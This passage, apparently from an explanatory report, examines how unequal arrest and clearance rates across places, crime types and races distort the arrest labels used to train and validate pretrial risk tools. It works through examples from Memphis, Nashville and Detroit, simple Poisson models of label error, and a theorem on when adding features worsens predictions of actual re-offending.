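| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For every offence, police made arrests more often when the offender was White, but the gap was large only for robbery and assault. Much of the gap disappeared in comparisons within the same state.

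Most of the six-point gap in arrest rates for murder comes from excluding cases that police cleared exceptionally, usually because the killer had died. These cases made up 14% of murders by White offenders and 5% of those by Black offenders. If they had stayed in the data as cases without an arrest, the arrest rates would have been about 63% for White offenders and 64% for Black offenders. Excluding them makes sense for a risk tool, which doesn't need to predict future arrests of people who have died.

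The analysis by Fogliato and colleagues is also limited to crimes in which the offender's race was recorded. About 70% of the murders they analysed ended in an arrest, compared with 58% of all murders in the 16 states. Many of the murders left out are probably ones in which nobody knows who the killer was. Researchers can't compare arrest rates by the offender's race for those cases, and those are the cases that leave a killer with a false 0 as an arrest label.

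Victims' descriptions suggest that Black and White offenders are about equally likely to be arrested once police know of a crime, but the raw NIBRS figures suggest that Black offenders are much less likely to be arrested. For aggravated assault, the NIBRS arrest rate for Black offenders was about 0.71 times the rate for White offenders. If that ratio applied to all serious nonfatal violence reported in 2018, police would have arrested about 74 Black people for every 100 White people. Beck's figures imply about 93. The two sources differ in their years, states and treatment of Hispanic people, so they don't flatly contradict each other.

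### Memphis, Nashville and Detroit

The gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders in NIBRS comes largely from where they commit their crimes. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders than for Black offenders. Police in Memphis made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders there were Black. In Nashville and its surrounding area, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black.

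Suppose each place had 1,000 simple assaults and its police treated Black and White offenders exactly alike.

| | Black offenders arrested | White offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 231 of 890 (26%) | 29 of 110 (26%) |
| Nashville | 308 of 570 (54%) | 232 of 430 (54%) |
| Both | 539 of 1,460 (37%) | 261 of 540 (48%) |

The combined figures have an 11-point gap, although there is no gap within either place. This is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within each part.

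Fogliato and colleagues report a gap of 15 points for the two areas together. Changing the number of assaults in each area can't raise the 11-point figure above 12, so the rest of the 15 points must come from small gaps within each area. Across Tennessee's 14 core cities, the racial gap within a city averaged only four points.

Memphis has a large effect because it accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders. If police everywhere else in Tennessee had made arrests at Nashville's rate, Memphis alone would have produced about 13 of the state's 20 points.

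Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Its police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state. They arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but the city accounted for 36% of Michigan's incidents with Black offenders and only 2% of those with White offenders. These figures imply that Detroit's low arrest rate produced about 8 points of the state's 14-point racial gap in arrest rates.

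South Carolina doesn't fit this pattern of one big city with a low arrest rate, because its ten-point gap was about as large in the core cities as in the surrounding areas. But as in most of the states, police forces there tended to have lower arrest rates where a larger share of offenders were Black.

A shortage of officers doesn't seem to explain the lower rates. Forces dealing with more Black offenders had somewhat more officers per resident and about the same number per incident, although the data don't show how many were detectives. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, as the benign neglect hypothesis predicts, or that residents who distrust the police may help them less.

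NIBRS data can't separate these explanations. The share of cases that police cleared exceptionally because the victim wouldn't cooperate was about the same across racial groups. That is weak evidence against a difference in cooperation. Police can clear a case this way only after they have identified the offender, so the share leaves out every case that went unsolved because nobody would name the offender.

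### Why one number for race is misleading

Fogliato and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each offence to estimate how the odds of arrest differ by the offender's race. The regressions control for the victim's race and age, any weapon or injury, the relationship between the offender and victim, the state and several features of the police force.

After adjustment for the recorded features, the odds of arrest were 27% higher for White than for Black offenders in robberies, but only 3% to 4% higher in assaults. For rape and murder, the differences were not statistically significant. Before adjustment, a White offender's odds of arrest for aggravated assault were about twice a Black offender's, so those features account for nearly all of that gap. Other features mattered far more than race. For example, the odds of arrest were about 56% lower when the robber was a stranger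 to the victim.

These results seem to support using violent arrests to measure violence, at least for assault, but they depend on the assumption that the offender's race has the same effect in every kind of incident. The researchers tested that assumption.

Suppose that when victims are White, police arrest 60% of White offenders and 50% of Black offenders, and that when victims are Black, they arrest 40% of White offenders and 50% of Black offenders. In data with equal numbers of White and Black victims, the average effect of the offender's race on arrest is zero. If 80% of the victims are White, White offenders appear six percentage points more likely than Black offenders to be arrested. If 80% are Black, White offenders appear six points less likely to be arrested. These results differ only because the mix of incidents changes, since police behave the same way in all three cases.

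A correctly specified model would estimate about the same effect of race whatever the mix of incidents. To test the model, Fogliato and colleagues divided the incidents by one feature at a time, such as the victim's race or the offender's age. They drew 100 random samples from each group and refitted the model to each sample. If the estimated effect of race varied between groups by more than chance would explain, the model was misspecified, meaning that its form didn't match the data.

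The estimates changed for every offence in the analysis, which excluded murder because there were too few cases. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested than Black offenders when the victim was White, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. For assaults, the difference was clearest in police forces that dealt with a mix of Black and White offenders, and weak or reversed where nearly all offenders belonged to one group. It was strong for middle-aged offenders and weak for young and old ones.

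A single coefficient for race therefore averages over the incidents in the data, and using data from a different set of states could change its size or even its sign. The same problem affects D'Alessio and Stolzenberg's estimates, which come from a similar but simpler model. A more complex model might fit better, but it could not adjust for what NIBRS doesn't record, such as whether witnesses cooperated.

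### Equal averages and unequal chances

Even if the racial mix in arrest records perfectly matched victims' descriptions of offenders, this would show only that Black and White offenders have similar chances of arrest on average. Suppose police arrest 40% of violent White offenders everywhere, but 60% of violent Black offenders in one city and 20% in another with the same number of violent Black offenders. Both racial groups average 40%, so the arrest records show the correct racial mix. Yet a violent Black offender in the first city is three times as likely to be labelled 1 as one in the second.

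Reported arrest rates differ between places by about this much. Police made an arrest in fewer than 35% of simple assaults in Arkansas, compared with 79% in Delaware and 82% in Vermont. Some of this difference may come from record-keeping, because a police force that leaves unsolved incidents out of its data will seem to solve nearly all of its cases. But even half of the difference would be larger than any of the racial gaps in the 16-state data.

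The chance of arrest also varies between people in the same place. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of offenders who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

Arrests for violent crime are probably a better basis than drug arrests for comparing Black and White Americans as groups. They are much less reliable for comparing individuals, such as two defendants from different cities, or a robber and someone who assaults an acquaintance. Pretrial tools rank individuals, so they have to make these less reliable comparisons.

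### Two offenders, one crime

If place and type of crime distort comparisons between races, researchers can compare people who committed the same crime together. *The Co-Offender as Counterfactual* (Lantz and Wenger, 2019) does this using NIBRS data on more than 400,000 criminal partnerships from 2003 to 2012. When a Black person and a White person commit a violent crime together, the victim, the place and the police force are the same for both. Each partner's outcome is therefore a rough estimate of what would have happened to the other if the other's race had been different.

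When Lantz and Wenger compared Black and White partners in the same crime, they found that the odds of arrest were 3.1% higher for the Black partner. If police arrested 40% of the White partners, they would arrest about 40.7% of the Black partners. In the wider data, however, incidents were less likely to end in an arrest when the offender was Black.

Both results can be true. Black offenders may more often commit crimes in places where police solve few of them, and still be slightly more likely to be arrested than White offenders who commit the same crime in the same place.

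Wenger goes too far in arguing that, with legal reasons for the difference removed, "what you're left with is bias and discrimination". Partners in the same crime may have played different roles, and NIBRS doesn't record which of them held the weapon. The victim may have recognised only one of them, or the police may already have had one partner's photograph and address. Discrimination could plausibly explain a gap this small, but so could these differences.

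Previous contact with the police could particularly affect who is arrested. In *The Usual Suspects*, Stolzenberg and colleagues (2020) found that an apparent difference in Black suspects' overall likelihood of arrest disappeared once the model included prior criminal records. But Black suspects who had a record and whose victims were White were almost three times as likely to be arrested. This exception is relevant to pretrial tools because everyone they score has been arrested at least once, and many have earlier convictions.

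Researchers still disagree about how much this matters for risk tools. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) analyzes data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and concludes from its estimates that arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. It acknowledges that it has not conclusively traced this bias to racial bias in arrests.

Neil and Zanger-Tishler reviewed the research on race and arrest for the *Annual Review of Criminology*. They describe several ways racially biased arrest records could bias a risk tool, but found that few researchers had tried to measure the size of that bias. Zilka and colleagues are among those who have tried, by estimating how many offences never appear in the arrest data.

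## How unequal clearance distorts the label

Even if people in two places offended equally often, different chances of arrest would give them different labels. A simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a released defendant commits an average of m crimes in the follow-up window. The actual number varies by chance and follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If each crime has the same chance, q, of leading to the defendant's arrest, the number of arrests also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of qm. The chance of no arrests is exp(−qm), so:

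chance of a label of 1 = 1 − exp(−qm)

If police caught the offender every time, q would be 1 and the formula would give the true re-offence rate, 1 − exp(−m). With an average of one crime per defendant, that rate is 63% rather than 100%, because some defendants commit more than one crime and others commit none.

Simple assault is a useful test case because it made up 71% of violent victimisations in 2025, according to *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026). Fogliato and colleagues found that police made an arrest in 26% of recorded simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. For illustration, suppose q equals these rates and defendants in both places commit an average of one assault. Then 23% of defendants in Memphis and 42% in Nashville would be labelled 1, although 63% in each place would have re-offended. Of the defendants labelled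 0, just over half in Memphis would have re-offended, compared with 37% in Nashville.

Those values of q are too high because they leave out assaults that nobody reported to police. Victims reported 40% of simple assaults in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. Applying that share to both cities lowers q to about 0.10 and 0.22, and the label rates to 10% and 19%.

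Reporting may also differ between the two cities. If victims reported 50% of assaults in Memphis and 30% in Nashville, the label rates would be 12% and 15%, and most of the gap would disappear.

### Rare and frequent offenders

The size of the distortion depends on how often people offend. The next table uses the original values of q, 0.26 and 0.54, and varies only m.

| Average crimes per defendant (m) | True re-offence rate | Label rate in Memphis | Label rate in Nashville | Nashville rate ÷ Memphis rate |
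|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 63% | 23% | 42% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 93% | 1.3 |

The relative distortion is greatest for people who offend rarely. If someone commits a single crime, the police have one chance to make an arrest, so doubling q roughly doubles the chance of a 1. If someone commits five, even a police force with a low arrest rate will probably make at least one arrest. The gap in percentage points, by contrast, is small for rare offenders, peaks at 26 points when m is about 2.6, and then shrinks.

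The formula also uses the same m for everyone in a city, but real offending is very uneven. Suppose defendants still commit one crime each on average, but a tenth of them commit an average of ten and the rest commit none. The true re-offence rate is then 10%, and the label rates are 9.3% in Memphis and just under 10% in Nashville. So if a few people commit nearly all the crime, and they are as easy to catch as anyone else, unequal arrest rates hardly affect the labels.

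A low label rate can mean little crime or few arrests, and labels alone can't show which, because they depend only on q multiplied by m. In New Mexico, about 8% of defendants in the lowest risk category had a new arrest or charge before their case ended. The formula would put their true re-offence rate at 15% if q were 0.5 and at 57% if q were 0.1.

### Estimating q in Washington

To infer the number of crimes from the number of arrests, researchers therefore need an estimate of q from another source. Blumstein and Cohen (1979) estimated q for Washington, DC, in *Estimation of Individual Crime Rates from Arrest Records*. Like the formula above, their model treats a person's arrest rate as their crime rate multiplied by q.

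They began with the number of arrests per reported crime, then corrected it for crimes that victims didn't report and for crimes with several offenders. Victims described an average of 2.3 robbers per robbery, so 100 robberies involve 230 people whom the police could arrest.

| Offence | Arrests per reported crime | Including unreported crimes | Allowing for several offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 55% | 29% | 11% |
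| Robbery | 23% | 16% | 7% |
| Burglary | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Car theft | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| Larceny | 12% | 4% | 3% |

These estimates are old and rough. They combine arrests from 1971 with a local victim survey from 1973 and national figures on the number of offenders. For burglary, only about 6% of incidents had any information on how many people took part. But the corrections themselves are sound, and they show that q can be far below the arrest rate for reported crimes. For robbery, q was less than a third of that rate.

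The type of crime can distort labels even more than the city. In the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied, police made an arrest in 50% of recorded aggravated assaults and 24% of recorded rapes. Victims reported 69% of aggravated assaults to police in 2024, but 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Multiplying these figures gives a q of about 35% for aggravated assault and 6% for rape, before any correction for several offenders. If defendants in two groups committed an average of one crime each, 29% of those who committed aggravated assaults would get a 1, compared with 6% of those who committed rapes. The arrest and survey figures come from different years and define sexual offences differently, but these differences are unlikely to account for a fivefold gap.

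### Drug arrests as a second stream

A label that counts any arrest includes drug offences. *Outcomes, Data, and Indicators of Violence at the Community Level* describes how police may record more minor crimes in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, while other crimes there go unrecorded because residents distrust the police.

The model can include both crimes with victims and drug crimes by adding up the expected arrests from each:

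chance of a label of 1 = 1 − exp(−(expected arrests for crimes with victims + expected arrests for drug crimes))

Suppose defendants in two invented places behave identically, each committing an average of 0.5 crimes with victims and 2 drug crimes. In place A, q is 0.2 for crimes with victims and 0.05 for drug crimes. The middle column shows place A if police search more people and q for drug crimes doubles to 0.10. In place B, police solve more of the crimes with victims but rarely search anyone, so q is 0.5 for crimes with victims and 0.01 for drug crimes.

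| | Place A | Place A with more searches | Place B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected arrests, crimes with victims | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected arrests, drug crimes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Label rate, any arrest | 18% | 26% | 24% |
| Label rate, crimes with victims only | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Label rate, drug crimes only | 10% | 18% | 2% |

With the any-arrest label, defendants in place B seem riskier before the extra searches and defendants in place A seem riskier after them, although nobody's behaviour has changed. If the label counts only crimes with victims, place B has the higher rate both before and after the searches, and if it counts only drug crimes, place A does. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which arrests the label includes.

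The two biases can also cancel out. If q for drug crimes in place A were 0.085, both places would have an any-arrest rate of 24%. The labels would still be inaccurate, because the same label would mean different things in the two places. In place A, 63% of the arrests would be for drugs, compared with 7% in place B.

Realistic values of q for drug crimes are hard to find. Blumstein and Cohen put q at 4% for narcotics offences, but they had no data on what share of these offences police learn about, so they arbitrarily assumed one in eight.

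The answer also depends on what counts as one crime. *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* reports 2.5 arrests a year for every 100 adult users. Users who had not finished high school had 3.6 arrests per 100, but they also bought cannabis more often, and their arrests per purchase were slightly below average. In the model's terms, they had a higher m and about the same q.

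Differences in how often people offend complicate comparisons by race. Zilka and colleagues estimate that Black and Hispanic men who commit drug offences are more likely to be arrested than White men who do. They calculate this from the share of people who report both an offence and an arrest, so a person who buys drugs once a year counts the same as one who buys every week. According to the cannabis study, which uses the same national survey, Black people accounted for 13% of users, 24% of purchases and 23% of drug arrests. Some of the racial gap in arrests per user may therefore come from more frequent purchases. The place of purchase may matter too, since buying outdoors is more likely to lead to arrest.

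### People who are harder to catch

We have assumed so far that q is the same for everyone who commits the same type of crime in the same place. Blumstein and Cohen made the same assumption and acknowledged that it ignores professional criminals who offend often and rarely get caught.

*Linking the Crime and Arrest Processes to Measure Variations in Individual Arrest* (Blumstein, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) later estimated how q varies between people. It found that people who commit more crimes have a lower risk of arrest per crime, but that police still arrest them more often overall. *Only a matter of time?* (Ouellet and Bouchard, 2016) used these estimates to calculate yearly arrest rates. For assault, the rates were 0.35 to 0.66 arrests a year for people who offend least often and 3.5 to 3.84 for those who offend most often. Over 114 days, the average time at risk in the New Mexico study,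 the formula gives the first group a 10% to 19% chance of a 1 and the second group a 66% to 70% chance.

The labels would therefore still put the most frequent offenders well above the least frequent ones. But a lower q for frequent offenders can shrink the difference or even reverse it. Suppose one person commits an average of two crimes with a q of 0.3, and another commits an average of 20 with a q of 0.05. The first has a 45% chance of being labeled 1, and the second has a 63% chance, despite committing ten times as many crimes. If the second person's q were 0.02, their chance would fall to 33%, and they would look safer than the first.

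Variation in q also weakens the reassuring result that label rates are nearly equal in cities where a few people commit nearly all the crime. If those people had only a quarter of the usual chance of arrest per crime, the label rates would be 4.8% in Memphis and 7.4% in Nashville.

Ouellet and Bouchard's own study suggests that skill affects q. They interviewed male prisoners around Montreal and analysed the criminal careers of 172 who had committed crimes for money. Men who earned more per crime were less likely to be arrested in a given month, and each man's risk was lower in the months when he earned more per crime. This held after adjusting for the number and mix of crimes, although Ouellet and Bouchard don't claim that higher earnings caused the lower risk.

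The men reported about 30 crimes in a typical active month, mostly drug sales and other trade in illegal goods and services. Their answers imply roughly one arrest for every 160 to 260 crimes, depending on whether the arrest that led to their current sentence counts. Even that rate may overstate q for similar offenders, because the sample included only people who had ended up in prison and left out those who were better at avoiding arrest.

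### Crimes away from home

As in the Baltimore example, crimes that people commit outside their own neighbourhood narrow the gap. Suppose two neighbourhoods in the same city had the Memphis and Nashville arrest rates, and residents of each committed 80% of their crimes at home and 20% in the other neighbourhood. If residents averaged one crime each, the label rates would be 27% and 38%, a gap of 11 points instead of 19.

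How far people travel to commit a crime probably depends on the crime. The FBI's *Simple Assault in the U.S. and Territories, 2022-2025* (2026) reports that 60% of simple assaults happen at residences. Many of these are presumably between people who live together, so the arrest rate where the offender lives should matter a lot. But the figure doesn't show whose home it was, and robbers or car thieves may travel further. Travel should make little difference to either gap for two cities as far apart as Memphis and Nashville.

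### Late arrests and older crimes

The formula assumes that police make any arrest before the follow-up window closes. Suppose Nashville's detectives always took 60 days to make an arrest. In a 114-day window, only assaults from the first 54 days could produce a label of 1, and the label rate would fall from 42% to 23%. Memphis would have the same rate if its police made every arrest immediately. Two forces with different clearance rates can therefore produce the same label rate if the one that solves more cases takes longer to make arrests.

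Most arrests come sooner than that. Blumstein and Cohen cite a 1975 Rand study in which officers made a third of all arrests at the scene. Of the remaining cases that went to investigators, 72% ended within a day, either with an arrest or because detectives suspended the investigation. Ouellet and Bouchard also observed that arrests generally came soon after the crime. Delay therefore probably has a small effect on labels for most offences, but a larger one for murders and other cases that take months to solve.

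Delay can also add 1s to the data, because some arrests during the window will be for crimes committed before the defendant's release. If defendants had been offending at the same rate in the 60 days before the window opened, arrests by Nashville's slow detectives for those older crimes would bring the label rate back to 42%.

The group's rate would then be correct only because errors in individual labels offset each other. A defendant who had stopped offending could get a 1 for an old assault, while another who committed an assault near the end of the window got a 0 because the arrest came too late. The PSA's violent outcome excludes older crimes, so it misses the late arrests and has no arrests for older crimes to offset them.

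Researchers can avoid some of these errors by using the date of the offence. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime*, which uses criminal records held in London, dates each offence by when the person committed it and uses the conviction date only if the offence date is missing. Applying this rule to arrest labels would remove the older crimes. To recover the late arrests, researchers would also have to keep checking the records for some time after the window closed.

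### False 1s

Someone who commits no crime at all can still get a 1. The simplest way to put this into the model is to add f, the average number of wrongful arrests per defendant during the window:

chance of a label of 1 = 1 − exp(−(qm + f))

Suppose f is 0.02 in Memphis, or one wrongful arrest for every 50 defendants. If defendants commit an average of one crime each, about 7% of their arrests are wrongful. If they commit an average of 0.1, the share is 43%. Wrongful arrests, like unequal arrest rates, therefore most distort the labels of people who rarely offend.

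Nobody knows the real value of f. Blumstein and Cohen argue that wrongful arrests are fairly rare. Only about 30% of arrests in Washington led to a conviction in 1974, but most of the other cases ended for reasons that had little to do with innocence, such as uncooperative witnesses, procedural problems or low priority in a crowded court. They conclude that convictions miss far more real crimes than arrests wrongly include.

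That argument is reasonable for estimating crime rates across thousands of people, which was their aim, but they accept that the presumption of innocence makes such an error unacceptable for a specific person. The evidence on dismissals is also weaker than it looks, since a witness may stop cooperating because the police have the wrong man. Fogliato and colleagues are less confident that wrongful arrests are rare. They cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious offences, and note that NIBRS doesn't identify them.

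Arrest counts are another reason for caution. *What About Crime* (Oliver, 2011) found that many areas record substantially more murder arrests than murders, sometimes ten times as many. Accomplices and old cases could explain a modest excess, but a tenfold excess suggests either that police arrested many people who had not killed anyone or that the data are wrong.

Other false 1s come from arrests that involve no new crime. In a federal study that followed more than 400,000 released prisoners for ten years, about 2% of arrests were for parole or probation violations, according to Prison Legal News' *Justice Department Releases Ten Year Recidivism Study*. The share could differ for pretrial defendants, who can be arrested for breaking their release conditions.

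Clerical mistakes and differences between records can produce errors in both directions. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia uses for prisoners. The tool's labels depend on complex legal rules about what counts as a repeat offence, and people can make mistakes when applying them.

*Youth recidivism* followed young people for two years. About 10% of them reported an arrest, caregivers reported one for 16.5%, and court records showed new charges for 35%. Not every charge followed an arrest, so the figures shouldn't match exactly. But a researcher using court records would assign a label of 1 to more than three times as many of the same young people as one using self-reports.

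## What a risk tool learns from distorted labels

A risk tool can learn differences in clearance rates between places even if it doesn't use addresses, because other facts about a defendant depend on where they live and where police have arrested them.

### Place without an address

The PSA takes these facts mostly from the criminal record. Seven of the nine factors that Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research lists, such as a pending charge or a past sentence to incarceration, can count against someone only after an earlier case. An unsolved robbery adds to none of them, which is why B, the unidentified robber from the first section, kept a lower score than A. People who commit the same crimes will tend to have longer records and higher scores in places where police solve more crimes.

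*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes that some tools also use facts about a person's life, such as prior employment. Jobs and housing vary between neighbourhoods, so data on either can indirectly reflect local policing. The PSA leaves both out of its score, but judges typically see a defendant's employment and housing history alongside it, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*.

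Suppose two cities have label rates of 23% and 42%, as in the last section's example based on Memphis and Nashville, although their defendants offend equally often. The cities have the same number of defendants. Renting has no effect on crime, but 80% of defendants in the first city rent their homes, compared with 20% in the second. Across both cities, 27% of renters and 38% of other defendants are labeled 1. A tool trained on these data would rate renters as lower risk, although 63% of both groups re-offend.

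Fogliato and colleagues argue that real tools trained on arrests will underestimate re-offending among the kinds of people who are more common in places where police make fewer arrests.

If the tool had no such clue about place, it would predict an arrest for 32% of defendants in both cities, which is too high for the first city and too low for the second. The prediction also depends on each city's share of the data. If 90% of the cases came from the second city, the tool would predict 40% in both.

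The PSA's developers examined 960 possible risk factors in their pooled data, according to Utah Courts. The cases came from federal courts, the District of Columbia and seven states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Ohio, Maine and Virginia. Of the four states that now use the PSA statewide, only Kentucky was in that data. Later validation studies have found that the tool also predicts arrests elsewhere, but a single points table can't fit every local arrest rate.

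*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) tested recidivism models outside the place where they were trained. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with a new offence on record than to a random person without one. For predicting any new offence within two years, standard models trained in Kentucky had an AUC 3.5 to 6 percentage points lower in Broward County, Florida, than models trained there. Models trained in Broward had an AUC 5.1 to 8.6 points lower in Kentucky than Kentucky's own models.

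Differences in clearance may explain some of this loss, but the two places also differ in their populations, laws and prosecution practices. Broward supplied only 1,956 records and Kentucky about 250,000, so the Broward models were probably less reliable wherever they were used. Recorded recidivism also peaked at different ages, between 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early to mid 30s in Kentucky, so points for youth that suit one place may not suit the other.

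### Crimes that police rarely solve

The same error can affect comparisons between types of crime. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools may underestimate sex offenders' risk of re-offending relative to that of people who commit aggravated assault, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Judges might then treat sex offenders more leniently than their real risk justifies.

The size of this error depends on whether people repeat the same type of crime. In the last section's example, the label rate was 6% for a group that committed only rapes and 29% for one that committed only aggravated assaults. If half of the first group's new crimes were aggravated assaults instead, its label rate would be 18%.

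The PSA treats all charges on the local list of violent offences alike, so being charged with rape rather than assault would not lower someone's score. But a person who has committed several unsolved rapes may have no convictions, and would then get fewer points than someone with a record of solved assaults.

### One arrest in two neighbourhoods

Low clearance therefore removes past crimes from a tool's inputs and new crimes from its labels. Suppose two people, D and E, each have one arrest in the past five years. In D's neighbourhood q is 0.25, and in E's it is 0.5. Neither has moved, and each commits crimes only in their own neighbourhood.

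Suppose also that the number of crimes people commit per year varies in the same way in both neighbourhoods, following a Gamma(1,1) distribution. The average is one crime a year, with most people below it and a few far above it. Someone who commits m crimes a year will have an average of 5qm arrests in five years, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution. Bayes' rule then gives the average yearly offending of people with a particular record:

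expected crimes per year = (1 + arrests in the past five years) ÷ (1 + 5q)

Multiplying by q gives the expected number of arrests.

| Next year | D (q = 0.25) | E (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crimes | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Expected arrests | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Chance of at least one crime | 52% | 40% |
| Chance of at least one arrest | 19% | 23% |

D is more likely to commit a crime, but E is more likely to be labelled 1. Where police solve few crimes, a single arrest suggests that the person has committed several others. Where police solve more, an arrest suggests fewer other crimes, but the person's next crime is more likely to lead to an arrest.

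A tool that used neighbourhood as an input would correctly rank E above D for arrests, but that order is wrong for crime. A tool that used only the number of past arrests would give them the same score, but would still underestimate risk in D's neighbourhood. People there average 1.25 arrests in five years, compared with 2.5 in E's neighbourhood, so they get lower scores for the same amount of crime.

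Longer records improve the tool's arrest predictions but don't solve this problem. If D and E each had one arrest in 20 years rather than one in five years, their expected numbers of arrests next year would be almost the same, 0.08 and 0.09. D would still be expected to commit nearly twice as many crimes as E, 0.33 compared with 0.18.

Zilka and colleagues looked for distorted records in existing tools, including the PSA and the VPRAI. They took 10,000 people with records in Harris County and used national surveys to estimate how many of their crimes had not led to an arrest. They assigned these unobserved crimes at random among people of the same race, age group and sex, giving more to those with more arrests for the same type of crime.

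Among people with similar arrest records, Black people scored higher than White people on the PSA's new-arrest scale by 1.1% of the scale's range. Among people with similar estimated crimes, the gap was 7.1%, or about a third of a point on the six-point scale. In these estimates, a larger share of Black people's crimes than of White people's had ended up on their records, which raised Black people's scores.

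This is the opposite of what the low arrest rates in Memphis and Detroit would produce. The types of crime may explain the difference, since Zilka and colleagues suggest that drug offences and drunk driving probably account for much of the bias in the new-arrest score. Their drug estimates don't adjust for how often people buy drugs, so the estimated gap may be too large. They also applied national arrest rates to one county, which can't capture low clearance in a city or neighbourhood. A tool could therefore overestimate the risk of some Black defendants because of drug arrests and underestimate the risk of others because of unsolved assaults.

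### When less information predicts crime better

In the example of D and E, information about the neighbourhood improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved a general theorem about such cases in the 2024 version of *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

Let Y be the true outcome, re-offence, and let Y′ be the arrest label. Let X be the features that every model uses, such as age and past arrests, and let Z be an extra feature, such as neighbourhood. A simple model predicts Y′ from X alone, and a complex model predicts it from X and Z. The theorem assumes that each model gives the correct average of Y′ for people with the same features, and that Y and Y′ have finite variance. If error means the average squared difference between the prediction and Y, then:

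error of the complex model − error of the simple model = V − 2C

V, which can't be negative, is how much adding Z reduces the unexplained variance in arrests. C is the average covariance between the complex model's predictions and re-offence among people with the same X. It is positive if the complex model tends to give higher scores to those who re-offend more, and negative if it tends to give them lower scores. If C is zero or negative, the complex model can't predict re-offence better than the simple one, and it does worse if their predictions differ at all.

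An easier test applies when Z is a single feature and the complex model's predictions change linearly with it. Leaving Z out will improve the prediction of crime if, among people with the same X, Z is correlated with arrests but is either uncorrelated with crime or correlated with it in the opposite direction. D and E fit this pattern, because among people with one past arrest, those in E's neighbourhood will have more new arrests and commit fewer new crimes.

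Adding information can still help under the theorem. It generally helps if the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to any feature. It also helps if the neighbourhood is related to crime strongly enough that 2C is greater than V.

Suppose people within each neighbourhood offend at more similar rates, and those in E's neighbourhood commit twice as many crimes on average as those in D's. If offending rates follow a Gamma(4,4) distribution in D's neighbourhood and a Gamma(4,2) distribution in E's, D's expected crimes next year would be 0.95 and E's would be 1.11. A tool that used neighbourhood would then rank D and E correctly for both arrests and crime.

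The researchers illustrate the gap between these cases using variables scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set the neighbourhood's direct effect on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests and the link between past and future behaviour all at 0.4. With these values, the easier test favours leaving out the neighbourhood only if its correlation with behaviour is below about 0.09, while the full formula favours leaving it out up to about 0.38. Between those values, the neighbourhood helps to identify people who commit more crime, but the complex model exaggerates its importance because the neighbourhood also affects arrests directly.

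### A county's arrests and simulated crimes

The researchers then used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Their simple model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests. Their complex model added whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

The data did not record who had actually re-offended, so the researchers simulated it. They assumed that the chance of a new crime depended on age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a high-arrest district. A number, ρ, set the effect of the district. In their formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of committing a new crime if the arrest took place outside a high-arrest district. If it took place inside one, the chance is 31% when ρ is −0.5 and 55% when ρ is 0.5.

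The simple model was better at ranking people by simulated crime when ρ was negative, and the complex model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The theorem's pattern can therefore appear with real arrest records, and with AUC instead of squared error. But the result doesn't show that courts should leave out location, because nobody knows the real value of ρ. A district may have many arrests because police patrol it heavily or because it has more crime, and these explanations could imply opposite signs for ρ.

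The researchers also ran a test in health care, where they had a better measure of the true outcome. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, although the aim is to find those with the greatest medical need. The researchers' data included later illness, so they could check the predictions against need. A model with 128 features about current health found more high-need patients than one with 150 features, which also included past costs and demographic information. The smaller model did so for every programme size they tested, and it also selected more Black patients.

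The health result is stronger evidence that extra features can do harm, but it doesn't show which features a court should drop. The theorem compares two models trained on the same distorted label, and both may still predict crime poorly. Leaving out neighbourhood doesn't add the unsolved crimes missing from D's record.

### Risk markers on people who do not re-offend

Heavy policing can also lengthen the records of people who will not commit another crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a simple model to study how this affects a warning flag for violence. The model counts risk markers, such as past convictions and missed court dates, and flags anyone with at least a certain number of them.

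The model compares a lightly policed group with a heavily policed one. It assumes that:

- both groups have the same rate of violent re-arrest
- people who will have a violent re-arrest are equally likely to have each marker in both groups
- people who won't are more likely to have each marker in the heavily policed group
- all markers count equally and, once group and outcome are known, are independent of one another

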